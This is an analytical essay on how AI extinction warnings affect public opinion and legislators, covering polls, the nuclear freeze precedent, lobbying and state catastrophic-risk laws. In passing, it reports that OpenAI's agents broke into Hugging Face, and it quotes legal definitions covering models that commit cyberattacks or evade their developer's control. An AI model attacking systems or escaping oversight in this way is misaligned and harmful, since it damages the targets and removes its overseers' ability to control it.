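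A friend of Soares who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson. The legislature passed it but the governor vetoed it, so the friend thought a slightly weaker version might have become law. Soares admits the bill's failure fits both views. As further evidence that bluntness works, he says five of the seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached about their book praised it strongly. But seven people is a very small sample, and praising a book is easier than voting for a ban.

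In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) recalls that people advised ControlAI, a campaign group that asks politicians to regulate superintelligence, to concentrate on "current issues" rather than extinction. The group has since briefed more than 150 British lawmakers about extinction, and 112 have backed its campaign. Alfour urges other policy groups to make sure their staff mention extinction whenever they talk to politicians.

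The 112 supporters show that politicians can sign a statement about extinction without being ridiculed out of office. But ControlAI didn't brief a second group of lawmakers about jobs, so we don't know whether that message would have won more supporters or fewer. Signing a campaign statement also commits a lawmaker to much less than a vote does.

### The honesty objection

Some people object to leading with nearer harms, even if it works, because it can mislead readers about a group's aims. Suppose Ruth works for a group that wants to halt superintelligence, and she privately considers job losses a minor problem. She writes a leaflet about jobs because jobs came first in a message test. Even if every sentence in it is true, readers will assume that the group exists to protect jobs and that the law it proposes is the best way to do so. If they knew what Ruth really wanted, some might prefer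 a group that works on retraining and unemployment pay.

Ruth also takes a practical risk, because an industry lobbyist who finds out what she thinks can tell reporters that the leaflet was a pretext. That would hurt her group the next time it warns about anything. None of the message tests would detect this harm, because the participants didn't know what the writers believed.

The objection applies to messages about nearer harms only when the speaker is pretending. Many people worry about both unemployment and extinction, and they can honestly start with whichever interests the audience. Sherman talks about children and data centres but says openly that extinction worries him most, so his listeners can judge for themselves. Ruth could do the same by adding a sentence to her leaflet, though we don't know how many readers she would lose.

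Honesty also limits how blunt a warning can be. According to MIRI's *Communications in Hard Mode*, the institute wants to sound "exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants (and no more)". Soares can say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, because he believes it. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% can't honestly say this, however well it does with audiences, and should instead say there is a small but unacceptable chance of extinction.

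A campaigner's hidden belief is not always about extinction. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) gives her impression that longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, now pay more attention than before to dangers from AI that would leave humanity alive. She suggests several possible reasons, including more hope that developers can make AI do what people intend, and more concern about how the United States is governed. For a campaigner who mainly fears that a few people will use AI to seize power, the extinction message would be the pretext.

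### What a better test would compare

Researchers could settle much of this dispute by experiment, though not whether Ruth's leaflet is honest enough. They could randomly assign people to a message about extinction, jobs, children or the Hugging Face break-in, or to no message. Afterwards they would ask for people's views on a worldwide halt separately from their views on safety tests and retraining, and offer everyone a real petition to sign.

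The main obstacle is the cost of recruiting enough people. Suppose 5% of people sign after reading about extinction and 6% after reading about jobs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 8,100 people for each message, nearly eight times as many as took part in Trippenbach and colleagues' entire test. A best-worst ranking is far cheaper, which helps explain why campaigners rely on it.

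Which message works better might well depend on the law being proposed. Messages about extinction could win more support for a worldwide halt, which makes little sense as a response to unemployment, while messages about jobs could win more support for retraining. In that case Trippenbach and colleagues would still need to show that public pressure over jobs leads to laws that also reduce the risk of extinction. A survey can't show this, because it depends on what legislators write after the pressure starts.

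## How long public concern lasts

Nearly all the experiments on AI messages measured people's reactions within minutes. A law can take years to pass, so a campaigner needs to know how much of the reaction will be left when legislators vote.

Concern can fade for several reasons. Maria, the hypothetical respondent who rates her worry about AI at 80 out of 100, reads an alarming article and moves up to 85. The article's persuasive effect may decay as she forgets most of it, and a month later she may be back at 80. Or her worry may still be 85, but a war has crowded AI out of her thoughts. Or she may read a second, equally alarming article that adds only one point, a weakening response to repetition that psychologists call habituation.

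Campaigners can't tell from a poll showing falling concern whether the concern faded with time, people got used to the warning, or another event, such as a war, drew their attention away. Repeating the warning helps if concern has faded, but it may also make people get used to it faster, and it does little if they are preoccupied with a war.

### How quickly persuasion wears off

Some of the best evidence on how quickly the effects of a message fade comes from election campaigns. In 2006, Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas let Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly choose where and when to run about $2 million of early advertising. The television ads had a strong effect on voting intentions, but it had mostly faded a week later.

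The effects of written arguments seem to last longer. Alexander Coppock and colleagues reported in 2018 that newspaper opinion pieces changed readers' views. About half of the effect remained after ten days, and it declined little more by the end of a month. The effects of a conversation may last even longer. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues described an experiment in which a chatbot argued with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later.

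Climate change is a closer match to AI risk, and the results there are less encouraging. Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood found in 2022 that science coverage made Americans' beliefs about climate change more accurate, but the improvement soon faded, and opinion articles by sceptics reversed some of it. People who read warnings about AI are likely to come across sceptics too.

A rough formula shows why the long-term share of an effect matters so much. Suppose a message adds E points to concern, a share r of that effect is permanent, and the rest halves every h days. After t days,

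remaining effect = E × [r + (1 − r) × 2^(−t/h)].

A message might add eight points 30 days before a vote, with the temporary part of the gain halving every five days. If none of the gain is permanent, about 0.1 points remain on the day of the vote. If 40% is permanent, 3.3 points remain. An experiment that ends on the first day would measure eight points in both cases.

Repeating a message can make up for the decay of its effect. If each weekly message raises concern by eight points and the whole effect halves every seven days, concern will eventually be eight points above its starting level just before each message and 16 points above it just after. But this assumes that the twentieth message works as well as the first. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures how much of the effect of an AI extinction warning is permanent, or how quickly the rest fades.

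### Competition for attention

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem rises and falls, a pattern he called the issue-attention cycle. At first only specialists worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. They gradually realize how much a solution would cost and whom it would hurt, and lose interest. In the last stage the problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, although agencies and programmes set up during the enthusiasm may carry on.

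Downs thought an issue was likely to go through this cycle if most people didn't suffer from the problem, the arrangements that caused it benefited many people or a powerful few, and the problem wasn't exciting in itself. AI risk meets the first two conditions but may not meet the third, since stories about escaped AI agents are exciting, and new incidents could revive attention.

Downs's main example, public concern about the environment, only partly supports his argument. Americans' concern declined after the first Earth Day in 1970 but rose again in the 1980s. A campaigner who loses the public's attention may therefore get another chance.

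A related idea, the "finite pool of worry", is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one thing makes them worry less about another. Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed it in 1991, and Elke Weber later applied it to climate change. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found some support for it in 2010. When unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched Google more for "unemployment" and less for "global warming".

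The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 people in the UK in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change. Matthew Sisco and colleagues, who studied worry and attention separately, found that the pandemic drew attention away from climate change but did not find that it reduced worry. British polls after Russia invaded Ukraine fit this result, because fear of nuclear war rose sharply while the share naming climate change as a likely cause of extinction hardly changed.

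Public attention to AI appears to be more limited than worry about it. Other news may keep AI off front pages and out of election campaigns without changing the public's opinion of it. Pollsters who only ask how worried people are would miss this drop in attention.

### Repeated bad news

The pandemic also let researchers observe how people react to daily alarming news. *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Dyer and Kolic, 2020) analysed about 19 million posts from 12 countries, written between March and June 2020. For each country and day, it compared the share of words expressing anxiety, anger and other emotions with the usual share on Twitter.

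Emotional language peaked in mid-to-late March, when many governments were imposing restrictions, and then declined. References to death became more common over the same period, and posts in English became more analytical in tone. On average across countries, people used fewer emotional words on days with more cases and deaths. People apparently paid more attention to the deaths while reacting to them less emotionally.

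Dyer and Kolic interpret this as psychophysical numbing, the weakening response to larger numbers. But the number of deaths and the time since the first alarm rose together for much of the period, so people may instead have been getting used to the pandemic. Daily deaths in Spain fell after early April, so numbing caused by large numbers should have worn off. Emotional language still declined there, as it did elsewhere, which fits habituation better than numbing.

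The results may also have other causes. The most frightened people could have stopped posting, and those who remained may have felt safer once they had changed their behaviour. Words are also a rough measure of feeling. In the United States, several word categories peaked again in late May, when the police killing of George Floyd set off protests. The people studied were also reacting to actual deaths, whereas people warned about AI are reacting to a repeated prediction.

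An earlier study that Dyer and Kolic cite indicates how steep the escalation would have to be. It found that the perceived size of a war's death toll grew with the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32, so a toll must be about nine times larger to seem twice as large. A campaigner who responded to flagging interest by making each warning more extreme would very quickly run out of larger numbers, because a death toll can't exceed the whole population.

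People may also get used to AI itself, but the polling evidence is mixed. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In April 2026, Chapman University found that 46% of weekly users were afraid that AI would harm the political process, compared with 55% of non-users. The polls used different questions, and the makeup of frequent users had also changed. In early 2023 they were enthusiasts and specialists, but by 2026 they included many ordinary people.

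### American concern before September 2026

Few polls about AI are comparable over several years, as Our World in Data points out. The best series on extinction comes from YouGov, which has asked Americans since April 2023 how concerned they are that AI will wipe out humanity. The table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned, including results from YouGov (2023), MarketingProfs and YouGov's June 2025 report.

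| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The first result probably does not show the normal level of concern, because YouGov asked the question shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause in AI development. Concern then fell by ten points in about 20 months, even though the Center for AI Safety published its statement in that period. It had regained most of that loss by June 2025, so the incidents of 2026 did not cause the recovery. A gradual fading of concern, the 2024 election and boredom with the subject could each explain the fall.

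The result doesn't seem to depend much on what people heard just before the question. In a second poll in April 2023, YouGov removed earlier questions that might have alarmed people and listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and 46% still said they were concerned. Rethink Priorities noted that respondents who said they were "concerned" might be describing how likely they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt.

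In an April 2023 survey, an estimated 72% of Americans worried only a little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. In the same organization's survey that June, just after the Center for AI Safety's statement, the figure was 68%. Even if the statement caused the whole change, it led only about one American in 25 to worry more than a little.

Daily worry about AI was also more strongly associated with expecting it to do net harm than with expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggested that people find job losses easier to imagine and may think about them more because they can do something to prepare. Worry about jobs has been steady. In YouGov polls, the share of American workers concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI was 35% in July 2023 and March 2024, 34% in August 2024 and 35% in June 2025. Concern about extinction rose and fell by up to ten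 percentage points over roughly the same period.

Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the Center for AI Safety's statement and the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Few worried people would type that exact phrase, so this is weak evidence about concern, but it suggests that the statement's publicity didn't hold the public's attention. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. In their June 2025 survey of five countries, AI still ranked low among important problems.

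Public opinion of AI in general worsened in 2026, before the September warnings. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less favorable, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to harm society had already risen from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. The two pollsters asked different questions, so it isn't clear when the decline began.

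### The surge of September 2026

In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger published his estimate. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and other executives soon agreed. Polling began almost immediately.

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll by Public First for Politico on 13–15 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters and Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September. The last column of the table shows whether each reported an earlier result for the same question.

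| Poll | What Americans said | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity | None |
| Quinnipiac | 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | None |
| Quinnipiac | 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | Little change since March |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society | 36% in August |

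The most alarming figures have no earlier result to compare them with. The 30-point gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 43% from June 2025 does not show that concern rose, because the questions differed. Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is much easier to agree with than the idea in YouGov's question, that AI "will cause" the end of the human race.

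Answers to the two questions that had been asked before hardly changed. The three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll since August could be chance, because the latest poll had a margin of error of three points and, if August's was similar, the difference between the two months has a margin of about four. The Quinnipiac University Poll had already reported in March that a growing number of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That growth came before the summer's incidents and the September warnings, and the figure stayed about the same afterwards.

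The warnings may still have had an effect, since someone can become more afraid of extinction without changing their mind about what AI does to their daily life. The clearest signs of a real increase come from two other series. After the summer's incidents, the share of Americans who named AI in response to the Existential Risk Observatory's open question was ten points higher than in December 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned in September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

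If concern about extinction becomes a liberal cause, it may last longer among liberals, who will keep hearing about it from politicians they trust, but it may spread less easily to everyone else. The divide was smaller in the Politico poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% of each group thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity.

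Reports of the Politico poll give different figures for its main result. The Express Tribune says 17% of Americans called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to 63%, the total in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Cumhuriyet's Turkish report, *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, gives a third instead of 26% for "moderate", probably because its writer misread a statement that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* gives 12% for "almost certain", but that is an average for six countries.

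Politico also asked what people thought of AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity. About half said the leaders believed it, while 26% saw the warnings as marketing to make AI products look more powerful or important. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many Americans apparently distrust these executives but still think their warnings are sincere.

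The polls' dates make it almost impossible to separate the effects of the resignation, the incidents and the executives' appeals. Politico's poll began the day after Amodei's essay, so it didn't measure opinion between the resignation and the essay. The Reuters/Ipsos comparison starts in August, after the break-in at Hugging Face had become public, so it mostly leaves out the first reaction to that incident. It also combines the effects of everything that happened in September, including further coverage of the break-in. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown, so the appeals reached most people.

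Support for slowing AI development is equally hard to compare over time. In April 2023, between 57% and 61% of Americans told YouGov they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on the wording. In September 2026, 48% told Politico that AI was "good enough" and that companies should pause development, while 31% wanted them to continue. The lower figure probably doesn't mean that support fell, since September 2026 was the most alarming month so far and the questions differed. Politico made people choose between two arguments and mentioned no six-month limit.

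Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. When Quinnipiac included the option of slowing down, 47% chose it, and only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Campaigners for a complete halt therefore can't assume that everyone who is worried about AI supports them.

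### Whether the concern held

Americans were still uneasy about AI in October. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported on 8 October that eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. A poll for ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos on 9–13 October found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. More people saw a high risk of hacking (73%), job losses (65%) and greater inequality (54%).

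These results can't show whether concern lasted, because nobody appears to have repeated the September questions about extinction. The ABC poll's 33% isn't evidence of a fall from Politico's 63%, because it leaves out everyone who sees only a moderate risk. The share who thought AI was bad for society was 39% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and 57% in the ABC poll three weeks later. That difference doesn't show that opinion worsened, because about half of the people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll were unsure or didn't answer, whereas nearly everyone in the ABC poll picked good or bad.

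One survey result widely reported in October came from answers given in April, before the incidents and the resignation. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) presented AI as climbing the list of American fears in Chapman University's annual survey. But according to Stoxos' Greek article *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* (2026), this was the first time the researchers had asked specifically about AI, so it couldn't have been on the earlier lists. The two AI fears in the top ten were harm to politics (51.9%) and harm to the economy (49.7%), not extinction.

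In November, a poll of 1,800 Russians found that 59% thought fears of losing control of AI were justified. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* rounds this up to "more than 60%". The poll had no earlier result for comparison.

There is even less sign that AI became a leading political issue. In June, 6% of voters had put it among their top two issues, and in October the top priorities were still the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. Research on limited attention would predict this, since a war and an election were competing with AI for airtime. A better test would be to ask the people from the September polls the same questions again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center is also well placed to measure any change, because its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys from before September that shared the same core questions.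 A third survey with those questions could show what changed and, if it came late enough, what lasted.

### When a predicted date passes

A warning with a date creates urgency, but the date may pass without a disaster. Research on false alarms suggests that this somewhat reduces credibility. In experiments published in 1984, Shlomo Breznitz told people to expect an electric shock and then cancelled it. They were less afraid the next time he threatened one.

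This effect can be deadly outside the laboratory. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that false alarms had little influence on whether South Carolina residents evacuated for later hurricanes. People may forgive a wrong hurricane forecast because they can see on television that the storm was real and hit someone else. If superintelligence doesn't arrive by the predicted date, people will have no similar visible evidence that the danger was real.

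Stating a probability may protect a forecaster's credibility. In a study by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants used overnight forecasts to decide whether to treat roads against ice. They trusted the forecasts more and made better decisions when the forecasts included the probability of freezing. If nothing happens by 2036, someone who said "10% by 2036" has a good defence, unlike someone who said "we will all be dead by 2036".

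That defence works only if people remember the 10%. The L.A. Times' summary had already shortened Hubinger's deadline from September 2036 to "this decade". In 2031, a sceptic could quote that summary as a failed prediction that Hubinger never made.

Climate campaigners have more experience with expired dates. In 2021, David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe and found that the dates of 48 had passed. Other dates are deadlines for action that only sound like predictions of catastrophe. In 2018, the UN's climate panel reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% between 2010 and 2030. Many people shortened this to "12 years to save the planet", but missing the 2030 deadline would not mean that the world ends that year.

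Climate predictions that failed by their stated dates haven't stopped Americans from worrying about global warming. In Gallup's polls, the share who worried a great deal about it rose from under 30% in 2010 to over 40% in 2020, though it might have risen further without the failed predictions.

Some AI researchers' predictions have also passed their deadlines. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, and he later admitted he had spoken too broadly. Critics can use this prediction against his warnings about extinction, although it concerned a different question. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over. The year in its title was earlier than its lead author's median forecast, so the scenario may look like a failure before the date he forecast has passed.

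A successful warning can also seem false afterwards. Before 1 January 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars to prevent computers from misreading the new year. Few serious failures followed, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax, though programmers had prevented some failures. If regulation prevents an AI catastrophe, campaigners may also be accused of inventing the danger.

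A near date may not create much urgency. Menon and Zhang found no significant difference in alarm when they varied when job-threatening AI would arrive. If that also holds for extinction, a campaigner who picks an early year risks their credibility for little gain. Campaigners would be safer attaching dates to events that are certain to happen, such as a vote in Congress, or to smaller events that people can check.

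### The nuclear freeze and *The Day After*

The nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s comes closest to being a completed campaign about human extinction. It began with a simple demand, written by the researcher Randall Forsberg in 1980, that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982, up to a million people demonstrated in New York. That November, eight of the nine states that voted on a freeze supported it.

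On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, ABC's television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans just before and after the broadcast and found almost no change in their views on nuclear weapons or defence policy. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, who also measured opinion at the time, reported limited political effects in 1985. Trippenbach and colleagues nevertheless count the film as a success.

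One reason may be that most Americans already supported a freeze and expected nuclear war to be horrific, and weeks of publicity had told them what the film would show. A film about an AI catastrophe might change more minds because far fewer people have settled views. The surveys also can't rule out that the film kept attention on nuclear war for a while or moved a few influential viewers. Ronald Reagan saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed".

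The freeze movement began before the film and had held its largest demonstration 17 months earlier. The film did not keep it going for long. Reagan opposed the freeze and won 49 states in November 1984. The campaign shrank, and in 1987 it merged with SANE, an older peace group. It had been a mass movement for about four years, far longer than the effect of a television advertisement lasts but shorter than the periods covered by many of the AI forecasts that campaigners quote.

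The movement against nuclear weapons had faded once before, after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing them above ground. The three countries continued to test underground and built many more weapons, but the fallout that had frightened parents was mostly gone. A campaign that wins a limited AI law could lose supporters in the same way, even if the law leaves most of the extinction risk in place.

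## From public concern to the decisions of governments

Most of the states that voted on a nuclear freeze in 1982 supported it, but the United States never adopted one. Public support doesn't turn into law by itself. Officials face many more problems than they can deal with, so campaigners need to know what makes them take up one problem rather than another.

### How a problem reaches the agenda

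In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described three largely separate processes. Officials come to see a condition as a problem, often after a crisis. Specialists work out proposals, which may go unused for years. Politics changes through elections, shifts in the public mood and pressure from organized groups. Occasionally the three coincide, and someone with a proposal ready can offer it as a solution to a current problem. Kingdon called this a policy window, and it usually closes quickly.

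A warning about extinction mainly helps with the first process. It may persuade a minister that AI is a problem, but the minister still needs a policy to propose.

Proposals can also come before the event that makes them popular. In March 2026, a group of British MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency (lgonza, 2026, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*). Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By the end of July, members of both American parties had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). The break-in may well have helped the American bill, but the idea of an emergency shutdown predated it.

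In the 1990s, Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied what he called focusing events. These are sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or could have, and that officials and the public learn about at the same time. Nobody has time to prepare, so groups that had been losing the argument get another chance to make their case. After failing for well over a decade to agree on a law about oil spills, Congress passed one in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. Birkland found that disasters lead to less change when no organized group is ready to use them.

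The Hugging Face break-in was a fairly weak focusing event by this definition. It injured nobody, and the news came out in stages, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns with ControlAI, told Ahmed she "could not believe how far down" she had to scroll to find reports of it.

When no such event has people's attention, an issue that many worry about but few rank highly tends to be decided by those who follow it closely. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues of low salience. This is because a legislator who ignores one of a voter's low priorities probably keeps the vote, while a company closely follows any bill that regulates its product.

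The companies have the staff to lobby governments. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. In Britain, lgonza counted more than 530 ministerial meetings between the AI industry and the government over about sixteen months. At the department responsible for technology, industry representatives outnumbered everyone else by 8.7 to 1. These figures show the companies' access to government, but not what they achieved with it. Amazon's lobbyists also work on taxes and delivery drivers, and ministers can still regulate the companies they meet.

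### What legislators respond to

The best experiment on AI messages and politicians took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages at random. Each message contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

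Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone in a legislator's office clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar on AI. Compared with the background message, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%. Schiff and Schiff concluded that the two work equally well. In *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, Schiff and Schiff (2024) add that the ethical messages did as well as the economic ones, regardless of the legislator's party.

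Those are relative increases, so they don't show how many offices responded. The person who clicked may also have been an assistant, and clicking on a link about AI doesn't commit anyone to a vote. None of the emails, as Schiff and Schiff describe them, warned about extinction. The experiment is good evidence that a legislator's office will look at a story about AI as readily as at a fact sheet, but it provides little evidence about which warnings lead to laws.

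Offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to respond, which suggests that campaigners get more attention if they contact legislators early. Offices in well-staffed legislatures were also more likely to respond, although the legislatures with the fewest staff probably need outside information the most.

Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that messages that tell a story can also undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. *Why Politicians Click*, a summary of research by Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg, reports that statistics and public opinion interested politicians most. So neither "politicians want stories" nor "politicians want numbers" is sound general advice for campaigners.

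The messenger may matter more than either. *Limits of Lobbying* describes four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, in which a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate advocate or professional lobbyists did. If this holds for AI, a campaign group might do better to brief the staff who write neutral bill summaries than to send its most eloquent speaker to legislators.

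CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state lawmakers follow both their constituents and national politicians, and that they follow politically engaged partisans most of all. Worry about extinction has grown among liberals but not among conservatives, so Democratic lawmakers may be hearing much more about it than Republican lawmakers are.

### Briefing lawmakers on extinction

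ControlAI has tried the blunt message on lawmakers more systematically than anyone else. Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez held 140 introductory briefings with British lawmakers or their staff. About 42% were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the Lords and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She asked them to support a statement that begins by citing Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives on "the risk of extinction from AI".

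When ControlAI first showed the statement to MPs and their staff, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed. lgonza puts the success rate at about 48.5% among those who had not supported the campaign before their meeting. These are the campaign's own numbers, and lgonza declares a conflict of interest in the article as a member of a group that collaborates with ControlAI.

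The signatures disprove the prediction that nobody would sign, but they are weaker evidence that the word "extinction" persuaded anyone. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who don't reply, and the 125 who signed are about 9% of all British lawmakers. An MP who thinks extinction is far-fetched but wants stricter rules for AI companies could also sign the statement without much discomfort. Its first sentence reports what experts have said, so it is true whatever the signatory thinks of the risk. The rest praises specialized AI, calls superintelligence a security threat and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation.

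García Martínez describes other causes too. The first ten supporters were the hardest to find. Once there were 40 or 50, they introduced ControlAI to their colleagues, and MPs joined more easily because people they trusted had done so. She also credits emails from constituents, the spread of sexualized deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. Any of these could have led MPs to sign a differently worded statement.

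One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez says she now brings up practical steps earlier in the conversation, which fits the research on efficacy.

Such briefings can be tested properly by assigning them at random. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes preparing briefings on 16 bills in a Southern state legislature and giving each of about 75 legislators four of them, chosen at random. He could then compare support for a bill among legislators who had been briefed on it and those who had not. ControlAI could similarly randomly choose which lawmakers hear about extinction first and which hear about cyberattacks first.

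Collecting signatures also does not guarantee a law. When lgonza wrote, the House of Commons had not yet considered the shutdown amendment. The British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on the most powerful systems, although more than 125 lawmakers had by then asked for binding regulation.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

American states have passed laws on catastrophic AI risk, and their definitions don't mention extinction. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model, or its storage, use or release, will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes:

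- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
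- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The original version covered "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage (*Guide to the RAISE Act*). According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace all of it with California's text, and the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise.

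The Illinois General Assembly followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which has the same threshold of more than 50 people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the whole definition virtually identical to the other two.

| Law | Term | People killed or seriously injured | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, draft of July 2025 | Catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
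| California SB 53, as passed | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York RAISE Act, original | Critical harm | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | Virtually the same as California |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | No number | No number |

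The figure of 50 seems to come more from bargaining and copying than from any theory of how people respond to numbers. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that industry lobbyists urged Illinois lawmakers to help create a "de facto" national standard. A company regulated by three states would rather follow one definition than three. The state Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5, but because the industry had its own reasons to want the bill, the vote doesn't show that warnings about catastrophe succeeded.

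Even officials shorten these definitions. The committee analysis of California's July 2025 draft (California State Assembly, 2025) summarizes the threshold as "more than 100 deaths", although the draft also counted serious injuries.

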